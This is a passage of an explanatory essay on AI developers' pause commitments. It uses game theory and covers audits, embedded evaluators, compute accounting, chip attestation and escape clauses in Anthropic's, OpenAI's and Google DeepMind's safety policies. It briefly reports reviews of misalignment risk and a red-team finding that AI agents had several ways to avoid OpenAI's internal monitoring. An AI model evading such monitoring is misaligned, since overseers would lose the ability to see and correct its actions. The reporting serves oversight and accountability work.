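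### When the facts change

A commitment that nobody can undo may force a developer to do the wrong thing. New research might show that a halted training run was safe. Or a third developer, Cedar, might ignore the pause and pull ahead with a model built with less care.

Suppose Alder can persuade Birch to hold back only by binding itself to a two-year pause. In the assurance game with *h* = 3 and *m* = 1, persuading Birch is worth 5 to a careful Alder. Suppose also that if the facts change during the pause, Alder can't respond and ends up 15 worse off than if it had never bound itself. The binding pause is worthwhile only if the chance of such a change is below 25%. A lot can change in AI in two years, and Anthropic's experience with its first RSP suggests the chance may be higher than that.

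But if Alder can abandon the pause whenever it thinks the facts have changed, an opportunistic developer could make the same commitment and abandon it just as easily, so Birch has no reason to rely on the pause. The commitment has to allow for new facts without letting Alder decide what they are.

Alder could name in advance the events that would release it from its commitment. The emergency exception in Anthropic's first RSP was fairly strict, because it applied only if a reckless developer was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version's footnote about competitors' safeguards was much easier to trigger. Alder could also leave the decision to people who don't profit from racing, such as trustees or a state attorney general, if they understand the technology and can get the information they need.

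Some commitments rarely become mistakes. Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic could promise minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require its board to approve the release of models above a certain capability level. These promises would demand little of Anthropic and would survive most surprises, so they give a rival less evidence of whether Anthropic would stop a training run.

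A notice period may be a better compromise for a pause. Alder could keep the right to resume training for any reason, but only 90 days after announcing that it will. If Birch can restart its own run within those 90 days, Alder gains no head start by ending the pause first, so Birch risks less by joining the pause. Birch would still need a way to check that Alder waits. Neither the RSP nor SB 53 requires a developer to give notice before weakening its framework.

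## Letting outsiders check

A 90-day notice period gives Birch little assurance if Alder can secretly restart its training run on the first day. A promise deters cheating only when *qL*, the chance of getting caught times the resulting loss, is at least as large as the temptation. Outside checks can raise *q*.

Suppose Alder would gain $2 billion by secretly resuming the run. A 10% chance of getting caught would deter it only if it expected to lose at least $20 billion when caught. If the chance were 80%, a loss of $2.5 billion would be enough.

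Suppose inspectors also have a 5% chance of wrongly accusing Alder of cheating when it has kept its word. Cheating then raises Alder's chance of punishment by 5 percentage points under the weak check, from 5% to 10%, and by 75 points under the strong one. The penalty needed to deter cheating rises to $40 billion under the weak check and about $2.7 billion under the strong one. An honest Alder would lose an average of $2 billion to false accusations under the weak check but about $130 million under the strong one, so a careful company has a selfish reason to want thorough inspectors.

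### What Birch would need confirmed

A release date is public, and accountants can trace money and staff time to a safety project. Showing that Alder isn't training a model is much harder, because an inspector has to rule out training at every place Alder could be doing it.

| Alder's restraint | What Birch needs confirmed | Where an inspector would look | What could still mislead Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
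| Delayed release | The model was ready earlier | Dated test results and launch plans | Alder delayed for commercial reasons |
| Safety spending | The staff and chips really work on safety | Payroll, project records, chip logs | Alder would have done the work anyway to improve its product |
| Halted training run | The run isn't continuing anywhere | Logs from every data center | Alder has chips the inspector doesn't know about |
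| Withheld internal model | Nobody at Alder is using it | Records of who ran which model | Alder uses a copy under another name |
| Wait before internal use | The full wait passed before research use | Dates of training and first use | Alder decides which models the rule covers |

An inspector also needs a claim precise enough to test. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra adds that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control.

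Restraint is easier to define than safety. Alder could promise that before January 15 it will use no more than 5,000 chips at once for pretraining, and an inspector could check whether Alder kept that promise without knowing whether the model is safe.

### Reading the developer's documents

The simplest check is to let outsiders read the developer's own account of its risks. Under its RSP, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. It covers the company's public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. If Anthropic finds it is using such an internal model between reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

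Anthropic has to get an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests one. Otherwise, it has to get one only when two conditions hold. First, the company has concluded that a model crosses its threshold for automated AI research, meaning that the model could replace all the company's researchers at a competitive cost or that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Second, the public report leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge the risk. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that the second condition holds.

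Anthropic chooses the reviewer, after consulting the board and with the Trust's approval. The reviewer must know how tests of AI can mislead and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The people doing the review can't have relatives, partners or housemates at Anthropic. They get 30 days with a version from which Anthropic has removed only what it must to obey the law or protect its legal rights.

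Anthropic can cut much more from the public version, including trade secrets, details that could help people cause harm, and private information. It has to disclose each cut, and the reviewer must comment publicly on whether the cuts are reasonable. The reviewer can't reveal confidential information but is free to criticize Anthropic.

Outside reviewers can find errors in a developer's safety argument. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was too small and coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. They would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone, but they accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the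 model's release, including METR's own tests.

In October METR reviewed Anthropic's August report, this time on the risk that misaligned models would do serious damage (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

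That kind of agreement may not last long, because the next model may be more capable. Jurkovic and colleagues also worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no cuts and the conclusions didn't change.

METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, according to METR's *Updates*, so the practice is only about a year old. Reviewers can expose bad reasoning, but if they see only documents, they have to trust that the documents are honest and complete. The reviews also assess how dangerous Anthropic's models are, which is a different question from Birch's, because a company can race while its models are still fairly safe.

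### Audits

An auditor compares a company's records with a stated rule and chooses which records to examine. To check Alder's safety spending, she might pick 50 people at random from the safety payroll, look at what they worked on, and compare their projects with the chip logs. Auditors have long experience of tracing money this way, but much less of deciding whether a filter that customers pay for counts as safety work.

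Anthropic promises that about once a year it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the RSP's main procedures. The review doesn't cover whether the results were safe. The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time even if the reports were wrong.

More companies committed to outside audits on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's commitments as voluntary. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reported that in December the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor "to monitor model safety" by December 31.

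Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The companies have until January 31, 2027, to put in place minimum standards for their internal controls, so an auditor could start work a month before there are standards to audit against. By the same date, each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

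The controls are meant to monitor models' alignment and keep the models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. A company might therefore pass every part of an audit of these controls while training new models as fast as it can. A rival that wants to know how fast the company is moving would need a different audit.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators and called this the key to verifying any promise about pacing. He wanted evaluators to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks.

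On October 15, Anthropic announced that the arrangement with METR had begun. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and described early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

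Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes. It can still demand that METR cut material in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architectures, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks those cuts are justified.

An evaluator with this access could learn from a job schedule, a budget meeting or a conversation at lunch that a halted run has resumed. That is much better than reading a report months later. But six people can't watch everything in a company that size, and a run hidden from Anthropic's risk teams might be hidden from METR too. Anthropic announced its pretraining delay on November 30, after METR had published its autumn reviews, so those reviews couldn't confirm it.

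Evaluators also depend on the company's own records and can't check what it never logged, though they can discover that logs are missing. In October a METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported on three weeks of testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models.

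Employees may notice what evaluators miss. If 100 people have to know about a secret training run and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Brundage has proposed rewarding anyone in the world who exposes a secret data center or a lab that shows auditors a different model from the one it uses. Such rewards would help most while training a model still takes many people, because fewer people will need to know about a secret run as AI takes over more of the work.

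As of early December 2026, Anthropic had used embedded evaluation for less than two months. In November, Amodei proposed requiring it by law, along with testing and auditing.

### Accounting for computing power

Large training runs need many chips for weeks, so an inspector can look for a hidden run by accounting for all the chips. She starts with a list of every chip Alder owns or rents and checks it against the records of chipmakers and cloud companies. She multiplies the number of chips by the hours in the period to get the total chip-hours available, then subtracts those Alder can show it used for customers, safety research and other permitted work.

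Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips and promises a six-week pause. The chips could supply about 101 million chip-hours in that time. If Alder can account for 96 million, it could have used at most 5 million on a secret run. If the halted run needed 30 million, Alder could have completed no more than a sixth of it.

The estimate is accurate only if the list is complete and the labels are correct. Alder might have rented chips through another company. It might also label training as serving customers, which is particularly easy with reinforcement learning because the model spends much of its time generating answers, as it does for customers. The inspector could compare the claimed customer traffic with what Alder bills its customers, but internal research isn't billed, so a company that uses its own models heavily could hide a lot of training there.

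Much of the data already exists because developers and cloud companies track chip use to plan and bill for it. Getting that data to outsiders in a form they can trust is the hard part. Anthropic says computing and training information is too commercially sensitive to publish.

Computing power is also harder to count across borders. Brundage argued in 2024 that without good tracking of computing power, rivals will always suspect a large organization of running a secret project, even if its known projects are harmless. He noted that the American agency responsible for tracking illicit chips abroad had a very small budget, and that journalists were doing some of the tracking instead.

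### Evidence from the chips themselves

Some chips can produce evidence that doesn't depend on Alder's paperwork. In *remote attestation*, a chip uses a secret key installed at the factory to sign a statement listing its firmware (built-in software) and settings. An inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. If Alder has altered the firmware, the statement won't match the expected version.

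This shows that an approved program is running on a genuine chip, but not what the program is being used for. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to find out. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model weights it was holding in memory. Alder would keep enough information about its training to explain where those weights came from. Inspectors would then examine a random sample of chips and repeat parts of the training to check Alder's account.

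The sample of chips an inspector checks can be small. If Alder secretly trains on 1,000 of its 100,000 chips, an inspector who examines 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But she has no chance if those 1,000 chips are missing from the list she samples from, so Shavit's plan also requires tracking chips from the factory.

Cloud customers already use commercial attestation of individual chips to protect their data, but methods for proving what an entire company has trained are still mostly research proposals. They would need records from older chips that weren't built to keep them, and software that works across different manufacturers' hardware. A developer that wanted to prove a pause in December 2026 would have to rely mainly on people and ordinary logs.

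### Whom a rival would believe

Suppose Birch thinks it equally likely that Alder has paused or is secretly training. An honest inspector would catch secret training 80% of the time and, for simplicity, would never accuse an innocent company. If Birch is certain the inspector is honest and she reports finding nothing, Birch should be 83% sure that Alder has paused, which is just enough for it to hold back in the assurance game with *h* = 2.2 and *m* = 1. But if Birch thinks there is a 40% chance that the inspector would cover up for Alder, a clean report makes Birch only 66% sure, so it races.

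The same report can satisfy a regulator but fail to persuade a rival. A regulator can demand the underlying records and punish lies, while a rival may never see the risk summaries that developers send to California under SB 53. A company that has had METR's staff in its offices has some basis for trusting their work elsewhere. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave the group access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information. If one team checked all four companies' pauses, each company would know from its own check how thoroughly the team had checked the others.

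A Chinese developer has much less reason than an American rival does to trust an American nonprofit or an auditor hired under an agreement with the White House. Attestation may not help, because the developer would have to trust the chipmaker's cryptographic keys. In 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected back doors in its chips, though Nvidia denied there were any. American companies would presumably be just as suspicious of an inspector chosen in Beijing.

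Nuclear powers dealt with this problem by sending their own inspectors. Brundage cites the on-site inspections under arms control treaties and the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists tested whether they could detect each other's underground nuclear explosions. The nuclear powers had years to negotiate the details, and a nuclear test shakes the ground, which instruments can detect. A halted training run leaves far less for a foreign inspector to measure, and the inspector might learn how to build a better model during the inspection.

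### Proof without giving away secrets

The evidence that would best convince Birch may also help it catch up. This problem arose in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its broadest conclusions, but Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to cut anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than it described for its embedded evaluators.

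The redactions matter because the public and private accounts differed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public Risk Report in August put the acceleration at less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

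In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly a doubling of the pace of progress.

METR's published estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed might make rivals hurry, even without the supporting evidence, and in some race models such news raises the risk. Cotra still wants evaluators to publish as much evidence as they can. Companies find it legally and socially hard to share details in private, so they learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish. Outside scientists can also use the evidence to judge how well the evaluators did their job.

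Her argument is strongest for safety methods, which rivals need to understand to copy. Birch needs much less information to confirm a pause. A neutral inspector could look at everything and publish one sentence: "Alder used no more than 5,000 chips for pretraining this month." Birch would learn nothing about how good the model is, except that Alder had a run worth pausing. Brundage suggests using neutral auditors this way, and points out that inspectors routinely check chemical factories for weapons production while protecting trade secrets.

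Alder could also publish a *cryptographic hash* of its training logs each day. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. A year later, when the logs are no longer commercially valuable, Alder could open them, and Birch could check that they match the hashes. A match would prove that Alder hadn't rewritten its logs, but not that they were true when it wrote them. The check would come too late to stop Alder from getting ahead during the pause, but it would make Alder more likely to be caught eventually.

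Brundage also suggests that governments require the same disclosures from every company, so that none puts itself at a disadvantage by going first.

Inspectors also have to keep developers' secrets, and an organization that holds secrets for several competitors is an obvious target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. It believed they hadn't reached any sensitive information. A developer could reduce the risk by keeping its data on its own computers and letting inspectors examine it there, as Anthropic does by issuing laptops. The inspectors would then depend on equipment the developer controls.

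### Auditors paid by the companies they check

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report favorably on the client. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues measured this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution. The auditors regularly reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the researchers randomly assigned auditors to factories, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

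METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by not charging for some of its work. It evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, although Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it (METR, 2026). METR also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't depend on fees from the companies it evaluates. But it still depends on them for access, and a developer that is offended by an evaluation may not let the evaluator see its next model.

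Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back whatever authority it has given the group. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw under the rules for accountants, which would generally disqualify someone who had lived with or dated the people being audited.

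The RSP's conflict rules address some of this by excluding reviewers who currently live with or date anyone at Anthropic, but they don't exclude friends or former colleagues. In September 2026, for example, Joe Benton announced that he had left Anthropic's safety team and would soon join METR. He knows where to look inside the company. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he accuses every frontier company of investing too little in safety, so he seems unlikely to go easy on Anthropic. But a rival that already distrusts Anthropic could still see him as one of Anthropic's own people.

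The objection about authority is harder to answer. Bank supervisors work for the government, which can fine a bank or order it to change. METR can publish its findings or withdraw, but it can't make Anthropic stop a training run or even keep giving METR's staff access. A law like the one Amodei proposed could take away Anthropic's power to end the arrangement.

Commercial auditors have other conflicts. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold its shares or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it is a commercial partner that helps businesses use Claude, so a damaging report could also hurt Accenture.

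Under the terms they agreed to in December, the signatories of the White House Accord each hire their own auditors. They could instead follow the Gujarat design by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

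## Restraint that depends on what rivals do

An auditor could confirm that Alder has paused, but Birch would still want to know what Alder will do if Birch keeps training. Anthropic and OpenAI left that open in 2026, because neither tied the length of its pauses to what competitors did. Alder could make the connection in three ways:

- It could make a *matching offer*, saying that it will hold back only if Birch does.
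- It could begin a *trial pause*, holding back first and resuming if Birch hasn't followed by a set date.
- It could pause with an *escape clause*, holding back unless a reckless rival is about to overtake it.

### What each design offers a rival

Each design combines a promise to hold back if Birch does with a threat to race if Birch races. Unless something binds Alder, Birch should believe the promise or the threat only if Alder would want to carry it out when the time came. With the same payoffs as before, that depends on the game:

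| Game (*h*, *m*) | Alder's payoff from Careful or Fast if Birch is Careful | Alder's payoff from Careful or Fast if Birch is Fast | What Birch can believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (1, 1) | 3 or 4 | −1 or 0 | The threat |
| Assurance game (3, 1) | 3 or 2 | −3 or −2 | The promise and the threat |
| Chicken (1, 3) | 3 or 4 | −1 or −2 | Neither |

Alder gives up nothing while it waits for Birch to accept a matching offer. In the assurance game, Birch can safely accept if it is sure of Alder's type. But if Birch makes the same offer, each company may wait for the other, and both can go on racing without breaking their word. In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch must also worry that Alder will race once Birch has stopped. In chicken, whichever company seems more determined to race can make the other give way, and then has no reason to stop.

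Alder can break the deadlock with a trial pause of, say, four weeks. In the assurance game, Birch does best to join at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, Birch gets 4 by racing while Alder is paused and 3 by joining, so it races until the deadline, then joins only if it cares enough about later rounds. In chicken, Birch keeps racing after the deadline because Alder would only hurt itself by resuming. Alder can therefore learn something from how quickly Birch responds. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such a trial was worthwhile for a leader even if the chance that its rival would match the pause was only about 17%.

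If Alder leads by six months and stops completely under an escape clause, Birch can race for almost six months before Alder responds. Birch will want to do this in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the assurance game. In the prisoner's dilemma, then, Alder carries out its threat only after losing most of its lead.

### Taking turns

In repeated games, Alder can play *tit for tat*, being Careful in the first round and then copying Birch's last move. Anatol Rapoport entered this strategy in two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod held around 1980, and it won both. Under a grim trigger, Alder would race forever after Birch raced once, but under tit for tat, Birch can restore cooperation by being Careful again.

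Tit for tat works badly when a player makes a mistake. Suppose *h* and *m* are both 1, and Alder wrongly concludes that Birch raced last quarter. Alder races this quarter while Birch is Careful. Next quarter each copies the other's last move, so Birch races and Alder is Careful, and the two keep alternating. Each averages 1.5 a quarter instead of 3. Such mistakes are likely when the restraint is a halted training run that outsiders can hardly see.

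Alder can end the cycle by sometimes overlooking an apparent breach. Birch gains 1 by racing for one quarter and loses 4 in the next if Alder retaliates. If Birch values next quarter's payoff as much as this quarter's, Alder can overlook up to three-quarters of apparent breaches and still give Birch no reason to cheat.

### Small steps and how large they must be

Two companies that are already racing need a way to start showing restraint. In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method for the Cold War called *graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction*, or GRIT. A country announces a series of small steps, explains their purpose, and invites its adversary to respond in kind. It carries out each step on schedule, even if the adversary has promised nothing. The adversary must be able to check the steps, and none should leave the country unable to defend itself. The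 country continues for a while even without a response, then makes later steps larger or smaller depending on what the adversary does.

Alder might announce in January that it will delay a training run by two weeks in February and let a neutral inspector see its chip logs in March, and that it will take larger steps if Birch matches either one. Anthropic's measures of November 2026 resemble the start of such a series of steps, because the company announced them publicly and limited what it gave up. But it did not offer to take a larger second step if competitors matched the first.

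Osgood wanted steps small enough to be safe. The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) why they must also be risky. An opportunist will make a trivial concession if it expects to exploit the trust it gains, so the step has to be large enough to deter an opportunist but small enough for a careful player to risk.

Suppose Alder and Birch each think there is a 30% chance that the other is careful (*h* = 3, *m* = 1) and a 70% chance that it is an opportunist (*h* = 1, *m* = 1). In a single round, a careful company holds back only if it is at least 50% sure that the other is careful, so both race. Now suppose the game has two rounds, with a share α of the stakes in the first. Careful companies hold back in the first round, and do so again in the second only if the other company also held back in the first.

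An opportunist that fakes caution gives up α in the first round, whichever type it faces. In return, it has a 30% chance of exploiting a careful rival in the second round, which is worth 4(1 − α). Faking doesn't pay if

α ≥ 0.3 × 4(1 − α), or α ≥ 55%.

A careful company that holds back in the first round gains α if its rival is careful and loses α if it isn't, for an average loss of 0.4α. It also has a 30% chance of gaining 5(1 − α) from joint restraint in the second round. It is willing to go first if

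0.3 × 5(1 − α) ≥ 0.4α, or α ≤ 79%.

The first round therefore has to account for between 55% and 79% of the stakes. If each company thinks there is only a 10% chance that the other is careful, the range falls to between 29% and 38%. Careful companies can still identify each other when trust is low, but they have to put less at stake in the first round.

The steps developers take in practice may be too small to distinguish a sincere developer from an opportunist. If the stakes were spread evenly over a three-year race, a six-week delay would account for about 4% of them, and an opportunist would gladly give that up to get its rival to stop. Such a delay can start an exchange of concessions, but a rival would need to see larger steps before trusting the developer to show restraint for the rest of the race.

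### Promises that take effect together

A contract could get both companies to show restraint in a single round, without either having to go first. But conditional promises can be circular. If Alder promises to do whatever Birch does, and Birch promises to do whatever Alder does, the promises don't determine what either will do.

In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Adam Kalai and three co-authors studied devices that commit a player to an action that depends on which device the other player chose. With a well-designed set of devices, two players can reach any outcome that gives each at least as much as it could guarantee itself alone.

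In the prisoner's dilemma, Alder and Birch could each deposit a signed text with a trustee. The text would commit the signer to be Careful if its rival had deposited the same text, and to be Fast otherwise. If both deposit it, both are Careful and each gets 3. If only Alder deposits it and Birch races, Alder races too and Birch gets 0, so Birch does better to sign.

A court would have to enforce the promise, someone would have to check that both companies kept it, and the arrangement would have to be legal under antitrust law. In the prisoner's dilemma, the court wouldn't need to enforce Alder's threat to race if Birch does, because Alder would want to race in that case anyway. In chicken, the court would have to order Alder to join a dangerous race against its interest, which no court is likely to do.

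### Escape clauses

The safety policies that developers began publishing in 2023 mostly depended on the developers' own models. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky used the term *if-then commitments* for promises such as Anthropic's original pledge to pause.

Karnofsky recognized that careful companies might keep such commitments while reckless ones rushed ahead. He suggested an escape clause that would let a company stop following its commitments if an actor outside the arrangement was "close to building more capable models than ours".

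This clause gives Birch little reason to hold back. Suppose Alder has four rivals and any one of them can trigger the clause by racing. If each independently has an 80% chance of holding back, the chance that all four do is 41%. If Birch is certain to hold back, that chance rises only to 51%. Birch may therefore give up its own progress and still see Alder resume because Cedar raced.

Karnofsky hoped in 2024 that this situation was not imminent, because the few developers likely to build the next generation of leading models had all shown interest in if-then commitments. He cited more detailed wording that METR had suggested in 2023. Under it, a developer could continue only if other companies' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted its other options, including pressing hard for regulation. It would also have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work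 was no longer safe. That admission would be painful, so a rival could expect a company to use METR's clause less readily.

OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has produced a highly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Birch would therefore learn if OpenAI used the clause, but OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met.

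Google DeepMind left itself more room in the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It wrote that some safeguards do much less for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others follow similar rules. It didn't name a competitor, set a standard of proof or commit to announcing a change, so a rival that improved its safeguards couldn't tell whether it had done enough to keep Google DeepMind's in place.

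### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI first. This works in the opposite way to an escape clause, because a rival's progress would trigger restraint. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

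An escape clause lets a developer speed up if a rival is reckless. OpenAI instead promised to reward a careful leader by no longer competing with it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a small lead accepted a 70% risk of disaster because it was afraid of being overtaken. If its only rival had credibly promised to step aside for a careful leader, the leader could have chosen complete safety and still won.

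But OpenAI decides whether another project is safety-conscious, shares its values and is close enough to AGI. Deciding that one meets these conditions would mean giving up its business, so OpenAI has a strong reason to find fault with the leading project. Karpf described Anthropic as winning in September 2026, and OpenAI went on competing with it. This doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. It could say that Anthropic wasn't close enough to AGI or that neither company was ahead, and no outsider could show that the condition had been met.

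### Anthropic's three scenarios

When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it added commitments that depend on what competitors do, set out in Appendix A of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy in early December 2026. In these commitments, a "highly capable" model is one that crosses the company's threshold for automated AI research.

| Scenario | What has to be true | What Anthropic promises |
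|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has, or is about to have, a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds their reduction in risk |
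| General upleveling | It has "strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The definition of a highly capable model may soon matter in practice. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

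In the first scenario, Anthropic would use up its lead. The commitment is much harder to trigger than to end, because it applies only if Anthropic has "clear evidence" of a lead, but Anthropic can stop when it "no longer" believes the lead is significant. If "clear" meant 90% sure, the commitment wouldn't bind a company that was 75% sure it was ahead.

A competitor that wanted Anthropic to slow down would therefore have to show that it was itself behind. Most AI companies instead say that their next model will be a great advance, because customers and investors prefer to hear that. Even an exaggerated claim of this kind might release Anthropic from its commitment.

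In the second scenario, Anthropic makes a matching offer to all close competitors at once, so one reckless competitor can prevent it from taking effect. Suppose two companies are right behind Anthropic, and only one can argue convincingly that its models are safe. The first commitment doesn't apply because Anthropic has no clear lead, and the second doesn't apply because one competitor lacks a strong safety argument. This may well be the usual case, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

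Even two careful companies could race without violating the second commitment. If Anthropic and a competitor both adopted it word for word, and neither could yet argue that its models were safe, neither would have to delay. Two companies making matching offers could get stuck in the same way.

Competitors can make the most use of the third scenario. If a company develops a cheap, effective safeguard and publishes the details, Anthropic has a reason to copy the safeguard. This could gradually raise safety standards, but it wouldn't necessarily slow anyone down.

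Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its "best judgment". It doesn't define "clear" or "strong". Its Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls about how to interpret the policy, and decides with the chief executive whether a risk assessment is good enough. Appendix A doesn't require Anthropic to announce that a scenario has begun or ended, or to let an outsider decide whether one has.

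A rival could improve its chances by letting evaluators that Anthropic trusts examine its models and safeguards. Anthropic invites this by writing that its commitments may help if other developers "invest in legible demonstrations" of their concern for safety. But the rival couldn't see Anthropic's evidence about the other competitors, so it couldn't work out whether Anthropic now had to delay.

In April 2026, Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the three scenarios don't cover. The six-week delay in November didn't depend on any of those scenarios. That flexibility makes sense for a company facing a danger it didn't foresee, but a rival can't secure a pause through its own actions when Anthropic has promised only to consider one.

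Amodei has set an even more demanding condition for a broader pause. In November he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amodei would support a pause at the frontier if it was verifiable and included China. OpenAI could not meet that condition by slowing down on its own.

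### The debate over stopping alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against SURA*, an essay opposing "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a definition of SURA in which supporters want safety-minded companies and countries to stop whether or not they expect others to keep racing, and want safety-minded employees to quit. Alexander objected that the supporters had no plan for what would happen if the race continued.

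He distinguished Plan A, a global pause, from Plan C, which covers everything people might do without one. He thought Plan A would probably fail, so he wanted people to work for it but also prepare for Plan C. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, summarized Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). In his summary, safety-minded companies race to widen their lead, stop together when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, and work on making one system safe. They release it just before their rivals catch up. This is similar to Anthropic's first scenario, except that several companies might use up their lead together.

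Irving (2026) replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that Alexander had attacked the weakest kind of unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic stops its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments. It moves the staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. This trial pause supplies the plan that Alexander said was missing.

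Alexander had himself made a similar complaint in *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a satirical dialogue on Astral Codex Ten. In it, a supporter keeps proposing a mutual pause with China, while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral one.

### Whether a pause would move anyone

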